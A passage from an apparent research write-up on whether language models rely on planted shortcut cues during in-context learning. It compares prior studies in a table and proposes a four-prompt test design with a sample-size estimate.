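None of the studies described here combines arbitrary labels, a minimal task description and an anti-shortcut test set in a current language model. The closest ones each lack something:

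| Study | Labels | Task description | Cue and correct label disagree in the test | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | usual words | minimal | yes | GPT-2 and OPT |
| Si and colleagues | 1 and 0 | none | yes | GPT-3 |
| Wei and colleagues, symbol tuning | arbitrary | none or full | no | Flan-PaLM |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | meaningless vectors | none | yes | small transformers, mostly on images |
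| Qiu and colleagues | usual words | full | no separate cue | up to Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 |

Si and colleagues came nearest, but their labels were not fully arbitrary and their models are several generations old.

A direct test would use the same demonstrations with the same planted cue in four prompts, one for each combination of usual or arbitrary labels with a full or minimal task description. It would score each prompt on texts where the cue agrees with the correct label and on texts where it doesn't. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would require roughly 1,100 test texts per prompt. Each prompt would also need several sets of demonstrations, so that the result doesn't depend on one set.
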